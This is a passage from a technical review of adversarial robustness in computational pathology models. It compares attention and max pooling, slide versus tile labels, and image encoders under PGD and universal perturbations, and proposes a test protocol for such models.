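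Above a certain size, larger changes made the attack less effective. Yao attributes this to the altered tiles losing attention, as in the example where their share drops to 5%, and sees it as a possible sign of innate robustness in weakly supervised models. That seems too generous, because accuracy that rises with the allowed size of the change is a sign that the attack is too weak. A single large step can easily overshoot, and an attack that takes many small steps and keeps the best result would probably remove the effect.

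Yao also tried two forms of adversarial training. The partial form trains only the attention module and classifier, on features extracted from attacked tiles. The full form also trains the encoder, and saves memory by passing only the attacked tiles through it and reusing stored features for the others. With ten altered tiles and changes of about 3 colour levels, both forms restored accuracy under attack to the level on clean slides. A model trained with five attacked tiles per slide also withstood attacks on more than five.

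These results are promising, but they were measured with the same one-step attack used in training. A network can learn to resist that attack and still fail against one with more steps. Yao is particularly doubtful about the partial form. The encoder stays as sensitive as before, so a tiny change in pixels can still produce a large change in features, and the retrained part may not have been trained on such changes.

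### Perturbations for one bag and for all bags

*Interpreting Vulnerabilities of Multi-Instance Learning to Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) describes two other attacks, one that computes a separate perturbation for each bag and one that computes a single "universal" perturbation meant to work on every bag in a data set. The paper argues that perturbations can be fatal in multiple-instance learning because information is available for the bag but not for every instance.

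Comparing such attacks with random noise is harder for bags than for single images, because the effect of noise depends on the pooling step. Suppose noise adds an independent random error with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each of 13,255 equal scores. Under mean pooling, most of the error cancels and the bag score changes by only about $\sigma/115$. Under max pooling, the largest positive error determines the bag score, which rises by about $3.9\sigma$. A max-pooling model may therefore look fragile under random noise for reasons largely unrelated to attacks.

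A universal perturbation can also defeat mean pooling. If the same pattern shifts every instance's score by $d$, the bag score also shifts by $d$ under mean pooling, max pooling, and attention pooling with unchanged weights. Averaging over thousands of tiles only protects against an attacker who can't alter most of them. An attacker who controls the scanner software, for instance, can alter every tile, so there is no reason to expect a large bag to help.

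An attacker may not have access to the model in use, so a perturbation is more dangerous if it transfers, meaning it also fools models it was not made for. *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025) describes a fixed, faint noise pattern that disrupts the features of several pathology encoders, and reports large drops in performance on multiple data sets. Because this pattern acts on the encoder, its success isn't evidence that slide labels cause the problem.

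### The missing control

Testing whether missing instance labels make a classifier easier to fool with perturbations requires a control model trained with those labels. Neither Yao nor Liu and colleagues included one, so their results don't show that bag labels made the classifiers easy to fool.

The control would be easy to run on bags of MNIST digits, where every digit already has a label. For pathology, researchers can derive a label for each tile from the tumour outlines in Camelyon16. Giving every tile its slide's label would not be a substitute, because most tiles in a tumour slide would then be mislabelled.

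Instance labels might not help much against the top-tile attack. If a slide contains ten tumour tiles, correct tile labels should teach the model to put most of its attention on those ten, so the attacker would still need to change only a few tiles. Bag labels could still make the model more vulnerable by teaching it to attend to the wrong tiles, such as blurred ones, or by giving it tile scores that are easier to change. Nobody yet knows which of these possibilities matters, but a control experiment would separate them.

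### The case for max pooling

Liu, Zhang and Zhang (2024), in *Position*, argue that pathology should return to max pooling because it is more robust. In their view, attention pooling lets a model use information from the whole slide, including irrelevant signs such as stain colour. A model with max pooling has to base a positive label on one tile, so it should learn what tumour cells look like.

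The FocusMIL paper acknowledges that ordinary max pooling often trains badly. mi-Net, a max-pooling model, fitted every slide label in the Camelyon16 training set but made almost random predictions on validation slides, apparently because it had memorised individual tiles. FocusMIL makes memorising harder by replacing each tile's features with a random draw from a learned distribution. It also trains on several slides at a time.

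They tested the models on slides from hospitals that had supplied no training data. In a separate colour test, they made a fifth of the tiles in normal training slides greener, then did the same to the tumour slides in the test set. The table gives the AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing. The first two columns of results are for the new hospitals, with an older and a newer encoder.

| Model | Pooling | New hospitals, ResNet-18 | New hospitals, PathGen-CLIP | Planted colour |
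|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABMIL (the model of Ilse and colleagues) | Attention | 0.788 | 0.926 | 0.007 |
| DTFD-MIL | Attention | 0.819 | 0.945 | 0.010 |
| mi-Net | Max | 0.507 | 0.944 | 0.805 |
| FocusMIL | Max | 0.872 | 0.953 | 0.868 |

In the planted-colour test, the attention models learned that green tiles mean a normal slide, and ranked nearly every tumour slide below the normal ones. On slides from new hospitals, the advantage of max pooling depends on the training method and almost disappears with the better encoder.

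None of these tests involves an adversarial perturbation, because none searches for the most harmful change. A change of hospital is natural, and the planted colour is the same for every slide. The formulas suggest that max pooling could do worse under a real attack on normal slides, since changing a single tile is enough to flip the prediction.

The colour test also favours max pooling because the green tiles were in the normal slides during training. A max-pooling model can't use a sign of normality, since a tile that looks very normal can't lower the highest score. If the green tiles had been in the tumour slides instead, the model could have fitted every label by giving green tiles a high score. An attacker could then have made the model classify a normal slide as positive by tinting one tile green.

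Memorisation could make false alarms even easier to cause. If a max-pooling model fits a tumour slide by memorising one of its normal tiles as positive, it creates a small positive region among normal tissue, like the region around a wrong label. An attacker then needs to move only one of thousands of normal tiles into that region. FocusMIL's random draws might reduce this risk, but Liu, Zhang and Zhang did not test FocusMIL under attack.

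*Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) studies natural shortcuts more cleanly. It gradually strengthens the association between hospital and diagnosis in the training set, while keeping the number of slides fixed and the test set free of any association. The fall in test performance measures how much the model relies on the hospital, but this again does not measure adversarial robustness.

### Training the attention with counterfactuals

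Chraki and colleagues keep attention pooling and try to make the attention more reliable. CAR-MIL has two attention modules that share an encoder and a classifier. The main one makes the prediction. During training, the second, "counterfactual" one looks for a similar set of attention scores that leads to a different prediction. With $F(u)$ for the class scores that result from attention scores $u$, the training loss is

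$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{CE}\left(F(u), y\right) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\left(F(u) - F(u^{\text{cf}}), y\right) + \lambda\, D(u, u^{\text{cf}})$$

CE is the cross-entropy after converting scores to probabilities. The second term trains the main module to give the true class more support than the counterfactual module does. The third term keeps the two sets of attention scores close.

On five pathology data sets, CAR-MIL was about as accurate as other attention models or better. On a difficult task, predicting a gene mutation from lung-cancer slides, the AUC rose from 74.0 to 78.1 out of 100, though the standard deviations were over 4 points. Its attention also seems more meaningful. When Chraki and colleagues deleted tiles in order of importance, CAR-MIL's confidence fell steadily, while a standard attention model's moved up and down.

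CAR-MIL might do badly under adversarial input changes, which are different from deleting tiles. A model whose confidence falls quickly without its top tiles depends heavily on them, and an attacker can use an accurate attention map to find them. The training loss could also increase sensitivity, because its second and third terms can both be small only if a slight change in attention has a large effect on the prediction. This is close to the opposite of what adversarial training encourages. Attacking both CAR-MIL and a standard attention model with the same encoder would show whether these effects matter in practice.

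A limit on how much attention any tile can attract may be more useful against hijacking. Ye, Hamidi and colleagues (2026), in *ASMIL*, stabilise attention with a second "anchor" model that uses a normalised sigmoid instead of softmax:

$$a_i = \frac{\mathrm{sigm}(u_i)}{\sum_j \mathrm{sigm}(u_j)}$$

Since the sigmoid never exceeds 1, a tile can't dominate unless the other tiles' values are very small. If the others average 0.1, ten altered tiles out of 13,255 can hold at most about 0.75% of the weight. Ye and colleagues introduced this design to prevent over-concentrated attention and did not present it as a defence against attacks. Its drawback is that ten real tumour tiles would face the same limit.

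### A test protocol for bag models

The following procedure adapts the general rules for fair comparisons so that they apply to bags. It needs a data set with instance labels, such as Camelyon16 or bags of MNIST digits.

1. **Cross the labels with the pooling.** Train one model on bag labels and one on bag and instance labels for each of mean, max and attention pooling, with the same bags and encoder. If the gap between label types is similar for all three, the labels probably matter in their own right. If the results differ only between pooling steps, the labels are not to blame.

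2. **Vary both the number of altered instances and the change per pixel.** Liu and colleagues found that altering up to eight tiles increased the damage more than enlarging the change to one tile from 4/255 to 64/255. Useful values for the number of instances are 1, 10, 100 and all of them.

3. **Choose instances by the same rule for every model.** Ranking by attention is impossible for mean and max pooling. Instead, alter candidate instances one at a time and keep those that move the bag score most. Random choice is a good second condition, since it shows what an attacker could do without searching.

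4. **Attack from the pixels to the bag prediction.** Use many steps and keep the best point. For attention pooling, add an attack on the attention scores before the softmax. Max pooling needs special care because the gradient of the bag score is zero for every instance except the highest-scoring one. PGD on a random tile would do nothing, and the model would look robust. To create a false alarm, the attack should raise the chosen tile's own score.

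5. **Check the attack with all instances altered.** The usual check with an unlimited pixel budget works only if the attacker controls the whole bag. With ten tiles, accuracy need not fall to zero, because mean pooling can legitimately withstand any change to a small enough share of the bag.

6. **Report false alarms and missed positives separately.** Overall robust accuracy depends on the mix of positive and negative bags, which can hide the asymmetry of max pooling. Results for positive bags should also be broken down by the number of positive instances, since small tumours are the easiest to hide.

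7. **Record scores and attention before and after.** The equation for $S' - S$ then splits the damage between changed scores and changed weights. If an attack becomes weaker at a larger budget, this record shows whether the altered tiles lost attention.

8. **Repeat over seeds and checkpoints.** Ye and colleagues found that attention kept shifting between tiles from one epoch to the next in four attention-based methods. A tile that dominates in one checkpoint may hardly count in the next, so a single checkpoint could give an unrepresentative result.

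9. **Compare the models slide by slide.** Camelyon16 has only 129 test slides, which gives a standard error of about 4.4 percentage points when robust accuracy is near 50%. Counting the slides on which only one of two models fails usually gives a more precise comparison than subtracting their accuracies.

10. **Keep natural changes in a separate table.** New hospitals, stains and planted colours are worth testing because they will affect more patients than attackers do. But a good result there can't stand in for an attack, and a model may well rank first in one table and last in the other.

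## Finding the fragile part of a pathology model: labels, architecture or image encoder

Slide classifiers are a useful case for tracing fragility to its source, because researchers can change their parts separately. A small final layer, the head, turns the encoder's features into a prediction. With a linear head, the score of a tile $x$ is

$$s(x) = w^\top h(x) + b$$

where $h$ is the encoder and $w$ and $b$ are the head's weights and offset. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the score by $w^\top[h(x+\delta) - h(x)]$. The encoder limits how far the features can move, and the labels that train the head determine which of those movements matter.

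In an invented example, one feature measures tumour cells and equals 2 in a tumour tile. Another measures a stain that happened to be stronger in the training slides with tumours, and equals 1 in the same tile. An attacker can lower the first by 1 and the second by 4. A head trained on tile labels might use only the tumour feature, so its score falls from 2 to 1 and the prediction does not change. A head trained on slide labels might also give the stain a weight of 0.5. Its score falls from 2.5 to −0.5, and the prediction flips because the labels led the head to use the stain. But if the attacker could lower the tumour feature by 3, both heads would fail and better labels would not help.

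### Two architectures trained on the same slide labels

In *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022) trained a convolutional ResNet and a vision transformer to distinguish three subtypes of kidney cancer. They trained on slides from 897 patients and tested on slides from 249 patients in Aachen. They took 100 random tiles from each slide and gave every tile the slide's label, so healthy kidney tissue in a slide of papillary cancer was labeled papillary cancer. To classify a patient, they averaged the tile predictions.

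The table gives the AUC, for which 0.5 is chance, under PGD with three small budgets on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | No attack | 0.00025 | 0.00075 | 0.0015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 0.960 | 0.919 | 0.749 | 0.429 |
| Vision transformer | 0.958 | 0.944 | 0.908 | 0.827 |
| ResNet, adversarially trained | 0.954 | 0.951 | 0.944 | 0.932 |
| Vision transformer, adversarially trained | 0.938 | 0.932 | 0.922 | 0.906 |

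Both networks were trained on the same slides and labels, so the labels can't explain the difference between 0.429 and 0.827. The number of parameters and the amount of pretraining data can't explain it by themselves either, because Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues found that BiT, a convolutional network with more of both than the ResNet, was about as fragile. Gradient masking is also an unlikely explanation, because the gradient-free Square Attack succeeded against the transformer less often than PGD did.

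PGD succeeded on 14.4% of tiles against the ResNet at a budget of 0.00025 and against the transformer at 0.0015, so by this measure the transformer withstands a change six times as large. The paper's abstract calls transformers "orders of magnitude more robust", which is too strong. After adversarial training, the ResNet is slightly ahead at every budget on the kidney task. On a second task, subtypes of stomach cancer, the adversarially trained transformer was still ahead at a budget of 0.0015, scoring 0.657 against the ResNet's 0.595.

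Adversarial training protected the ResNet against AutoAttack as well as PGD. AutoAttack's success rate at 0.0015 fell from 48.7% to 6.9%. But the training made the ResNet more vulnerable to AdvDrop, an attack that removes fine image detail instead of adding noise. AdvDrop's success rate at its strongest setting rose from 55.8% to 75.8%.

At a budget of 0.1, which should be enough to fool an ordinary network on almost any tile, AutoAttack succeeded on only 54.9% of tiles for the ResNet, 58.0% for BiT and 55.8% for the transformer. Square Attack had exactly the same rates. This is probably because both attacks skip tiles that a network already gets wrong, so their success rates can't exceed the network's accuracy. If so, AutoAttack at a budget of 0.0015 fooled about 89% of the tiles that the ResNet had classified correctly, and 24% of those that the transformer had.

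The labels could also explain a tile accuracy of only 55% to 58%. The test tiles inherit their labels too, and no network can reliably predict a cancer subtype from a tile of healthy kidney. Averaging the predictions for 100 tiles per slide can still rank the patients well.

### Fragility with tile labels

Models trained on much more detailed labels are fragile too. In *Now You See It, Now You Don't*, Foote, Asif and colleagues (2021) used a breast tissue data set with labels for individual cell nuclei. They called an image positive if it contained at least five tumour cells and negative if it contained none, which gave 2,035 images. A ResNet-18 trained on these labels was 89% accurate. PGD made it misclassify every image they attacked, even when no pixel could change by more than 0.5 on the scale from 0 to 255.

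They chose 0.5 because it is the smallest change that can alter a stored pixel value. The largest budget in the kidney table, 0.0015, is 0.38 on this scale, so rounding would erase the attack if an attacker saved the altered tile as an ordinary image file. The kidney experiment is still a good test of a network's sensitivity, but a real attack of this size would need access to the software that feeds images to the network.

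In *THUNDER*, Marza, Fillioux and colleagues (2025) compared 23 encoders at the same nominal budget of 0.0015. They froze each encoder, trained a linear head on each of 12 classification data sets, most of which have labels for individual tiles, and attacked the resulting classifiers with PGD. F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 100 that balances false alarms against missed cases, fell by an average of 33.6 points for the best encoder, Virchow2, and at least 69.3 for the worst. Most recent pathology encoders are vision transformers, so using a transformer does not by itself make a model robust.

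These are absolute drops, which favour encoders that start with a lower score. Phikon and UNI2-h, for example, lose almost the same amount, 34.4 and 34.3 points. But UNI2-h starts about 5.5 points higher, at 83.9, so its F1 score under attack is about 50, compared with 44 for Phikon.

### One pattern for every tile

Most newer pathology encoders are self-supervised, meaning that they learn from the images without any diagnoses. An attack on such an encoder doesn't need diagnoses either. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, the journal version of the 2025 work on a fixed noise pattern, looked for a single pattern $p$ that achieves

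$$\min_{\|p\|_\infty \le 20} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \cos\left(h(x_i),\, h(x_i+p)\right)$$

on the pixel scale from 0 to 255. The cosine is 1 when the features before and after the attack point in the same direction, so minimising it turns the features away from where they were. At each step, Wang and colleagues applied only a random half of the pattern and ignored gradients through the encoder's attention. Both measures keep the pattern from depending too much on one encoder. With 900 images, the whole process took about 13 minutes.

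They then tested the pattern on new images of nine kinds of tissue, using linear heads trained on hand-annotated tiles. A pattern made for UNI2-h reduced that encoder's accuracy from 97.4% to 12.3%, which is about chance. It also reduced the accuracy of encoders that weren't used to make it, from 97.2% to 25.5% for Virchow2 and from 96.4% to 48.7% for Prov-GigaPath. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect. On another data set, the pattern reduced the accuracy of KimiaNet, a convolutional encoder, from 92.8% to 46.9%.

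This seems to contradict the finding that transformers are robust, but the attacks were of very different sizes.

| Experiment | Labels used in training | Attack | Largest change, on a scale of 0 to 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues, small budgets | Slide labels copied to tiles | Separate for each tile | 0.06 to 0.38 |
| Marza and colleagues | Mostly tile labels | Separate for each tile | 0.38 |
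| Foote and colleagues, smallest budget | Tile labels from annotated nuclei | Separate for each image | 0.5 |
| Wang and colleagues | Hand-annotated tile labels | One pattern for all tiles | 20 |
| Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues, large budget | Slide labels copied to tiles | Separate for each tile | 25.5 |

The universal pattern is 52 times as strong as the largest of the three small attacks on the kidney models. In the last row, where the attack strength is closest to that of the universal pattern, PGD succeeded on 64.0% of tiles for the ResNet and 60.9% for the transformer. The transformer's advantage had nearly disappeared, as expected from the later study.

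A universal pattern needs a larger budget partly because it has to work on every image. When Wang and colleagues made a separate perturbation for each tile, accuracy on those tiles fell to 0%, but the same perturbations left accuracy on other tiles at 95.0%.

They also tried the attack on SlideChat, a model that answers questions about whole slides, using a pattern made for its encoder. Its accuracy in predicting whether a breast tumour has oestrogen receptors fell from 79.3% to 60.6%, but its average accuracy over all slide tasks fell only from 54.2% to 49.1%. They conclude that combining tiles doesn't smooth out the damage. The small average drop makes this doubtful as a general claim, though SlideChat may have had little accuracy to lose, since it started at 54.2%.

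Defending the encoder proved difficult. Blurring the images stopped the standard attack pattern from working, but it also removed detail that pathologists need, and a new pattern designed to withstand the blur still worked. Robustness tokens, which are extra inputs trained to stabilise an encoder, raised UNI2-h's accuracy under attack only from 12.3% to 14.4% and lowered Prov-GigaPath's from 48.7% to 10.0%.

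### Scanners and hospitals as natural perturbations

Slides also differ because laboratories use different stains and scanners, and encoders pick up these differences along with the disease. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of prostate-cancer slides, tested seven encoders and found that their features predicted which slide a tile came from with 81% to 90% accuracy. HistoEncoder, which was trained specifically on prostate tissue, classified tiles from new slides most accurately, at 59.7%, but its features also had the strongest slide-specific signatures.

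Slide signatures could make weak labels more harmful. A model trained with slide labels can fit its training data by memorising which diagnosis goes with each slide's signature. This works less well with tile labels, because the tumour tiles and normal tiles of one slide share a signature but have different labels. The harm from slide labels may therefore depend on the encoder, although nobody seems to have tested this.

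*Do Center Biases Propagate?* scores encoders and pooling methods by their test accuracy, averaged over increasingly strong links between hospital and diagnosis in the training slides. With attention pooling, the six encoders' scores ranged from 67.3 to 85.0, though part of this range reflects differences in ordinary accuracy. Switching to a transformer-based pooling method lowered the score by only 1.2 points on average, so the choice of encoder mattered far more than the choice between these two pooling methods. ComBat, a statistical correction that removes each hospital's typical shift and scale from the features, lowered the score in 34 of 48 cases.

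CONCH and KEEP, which were trained on images together with text, had the weakest hospital signatures of the encoders in that study. Marza and colleagues found that small PGD attacks generally hurt encoders of this type more than they hurt pathology encoders trained on images alone. Choosing an encoder for its stability across hospitals could therefore mean choosing one that is easier to attack.

Training against scanner effects can still help with both problems. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ten encoders to be less sensitive to scanners and stains. Before fine-tuning, the features of one encoder, Phikon-v2, grouped tiles by hospital and not at all by whether they contained a tumour. After fine-tuning, they grouped tiles by whether they contained a tumour instead, even for hospitals outside the fine-tuning data.

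Filiot and colleagues also ran the THUNDER attack before and after. The F1 loss fell for all ten encoders, from an average of 35.3 points to 26.2. The data sets, labels and type of head stayed the same, so this is good evidence that part of the fragility lies in the encoder.

| Encoder | Robustness to hospital effects (maximum 1) | F1 points lost under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 0.86, then 0.92 | 31.1, then 7.7 |
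| Prov-GigaPath | 0.62, then 0.89 | 40.6, then 28.6 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47, then 0.81 | 41.9, then 38.8 |

The two kinds of robustness didn't improve in proportion. Phikon-v2 gained the most against hospital effects and almost the least against the attack. Virchow2 did so much better than the others that its result needs checking with AutoAttack. These tests used mixed precision, which does part of the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers. In the common half-precision format, numbers just below 1 are about 0.0005 apart, so rounding could easily distort an attack of 0.0015.

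### Slide membership as a training signal

Even without a diagnosis, it is usually known which tiles come from the same slide and which slides come from the same patient. Malik, Kunhimon and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Self-Supervised Adversarial Training for Robust Vision Models in Histopathology*, use this information to train an encoder. For each level $l$ (patch, slide or patient), their loss is

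$$\mathcal{L}^{l} = -\sum_{i} \frac{1}{|H_l(i)|}\sum_{j \in H_l(i)} \log \frac{e^{z_i \cdot z_j/\tau}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{z_i \cdot z_k/\tau}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the encoder's representation of image $i$ and $\tau$ is a constant. The set $H_l(i)$ contains the images grouped with $i$ at level $l$, which are altered copies of the same patch, patches from the same slide, or patches from the same patient. The loss is low when images in the same group have similar representations. Training sums the losses for the three levels, perturbs each image with five steps of PGD at 8/255 to raise the total, and then updates the encoder to lower it.

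Malik and colleagues tested the method on brain-tumour slides in seven classes, with 243 patients for training and 60 for validation. They classified each tile by the labels of the most similar training tiles. These are the slide accuracies for a ResNet-50 trained from scratch:

| Training | No attack | PGD, 4/255 | PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three levels, not adversarial | 89.1% | 9.7% | 3.1% |
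| Patch level only, adversarial | 58.4% | 57.2% | 56.8% |
| All three levels, adversarial | 76.3% | 77.0% | 75.1% |

In the last row, accuracy is higher under the weaker attack than with no attack. Patient-level accuracy rose from 76.7% to 78.3%, a difference of one patient out of 60. True robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, so this attack failed to find some errors. In this test, the attack took ten steps to move each image's features away from their original position, without aiming for a wrong class, so it could accidentally push a misclassified image into the correct class.

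The attack reduced the ordinary model to 3.1%, so it is effective against that model. But the adversarially trained encoder was trained to resist very similar attacks on its features, so its 75.1% is probably too high. A stronger test would attack the final classification directly, use more steps, and count a slide as robust only if the model also classified it correctly without the attack.

The average improvement of 54.31% in the abstract is relative to a model without adversarial training. Over patch-level adversarial training alone, the average gain in the same tests is about 9 points. Most of the benefit in the table seems to be better accuracy, not greater stability. The patch-level model keeps 97% of its clean accuracy at 8/255, and the full method keeps 98%.

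Training on slide membership might make an encoder work less well at other hospitals. It rewards the encoder for giving all the tiles of a slide similar features, and encoding the slide's stain is an easy way to do that. Filiot and colleagues trained their encoders to ignore this kind of signal. Testing Malik's encoder on slides from a new scanner would show whether it has this problem.

### Slide labels against tile labels on the same slides

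None of these studies varies the labels while keeping the slides, encoder and attack the same, so they don't show how much of a model's fragility comes from slide labels. Models trained with tile labels also failed under tiny attacks, so weak labels are not necessary for fragility. Changing the architecture, encoder or training method made a large difference even when the labels stayed the same. Slide labels may add to the problem, particularly where they lead a model to rely on stains or other slide signatures.

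Camelyon16 would be a good data set for finding the fragile part of a pathology model because it includes tumour outlines. Dehaene, Camara and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervision Closes the Gap Between Weak and Strong Supervision in Histology*, reached a test AUC of 98.7 out of 100 with slide labels alone, against 99.3 for an earlier model trained on tile labels. This small gap suggests that differences in clean accuracy need not complicate a comparison of robustness much. However, the two models differed in more than their labels, and the study did not test either one against adversarial attacks. The encoder mattered far more for clean accuracy. With the same slide labels and pooling, replacing an encoder trained on everyday photographs with one trained on unlabelled tissue tiles raised the AUC from 82.9 to 98.7.

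The missing experiment would compare a head trained on slide labels with an otherwise identical head that also gets tile labels, first with a frozen encoder and then with the encoder fine-tuned along with the head. If the two heads differ in robustness when the encoder is frozen, the labels must have changed how the head uses the features. If they differ only when the encoder is fine-tuned, the labels have probably changed the features themselves.

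Repeating the experiment with Phikon-v2 and its fine-tuned version, both public, would show whether slide labels do less harm when the encoder carries less information about the scanner. Camelyon16 comes from two hospitals, so the experimenter could also choose training slides so that hospital correlates with diagnosis. If slide signatures are the problem, this correlation should harm the head trained on slide labels more.

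The attack on each slide should be designed separately for each model, against that model's own head. If the encoder is frozen, a universal pattern like the one Wang and colleagues made is a useful addition. It doesn't depend on the head, so it moves the features of a given tile by the same amount for both models, and any difference in the damage must come from the heads.

The budgets should run from well below 0.0015 to at least 8/255. The main obstacle is computing time. According to Marza and colleagues, extracting Virchow2 features once for all 400 Camelyon16 slides takes about 42 hours on a V100 GPU. If each attack step takes about three times as long as extracting the features, a 50-step attack on every tile of the 130 test slides would take roughly 2,000 hours per model and budget. Using 100 tiles per slide, as Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues did, would make the experiment feasible,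 but the sample would have to include tumour tiles from every positive slide, since 100 random tiles could easily miss a small metastasis.
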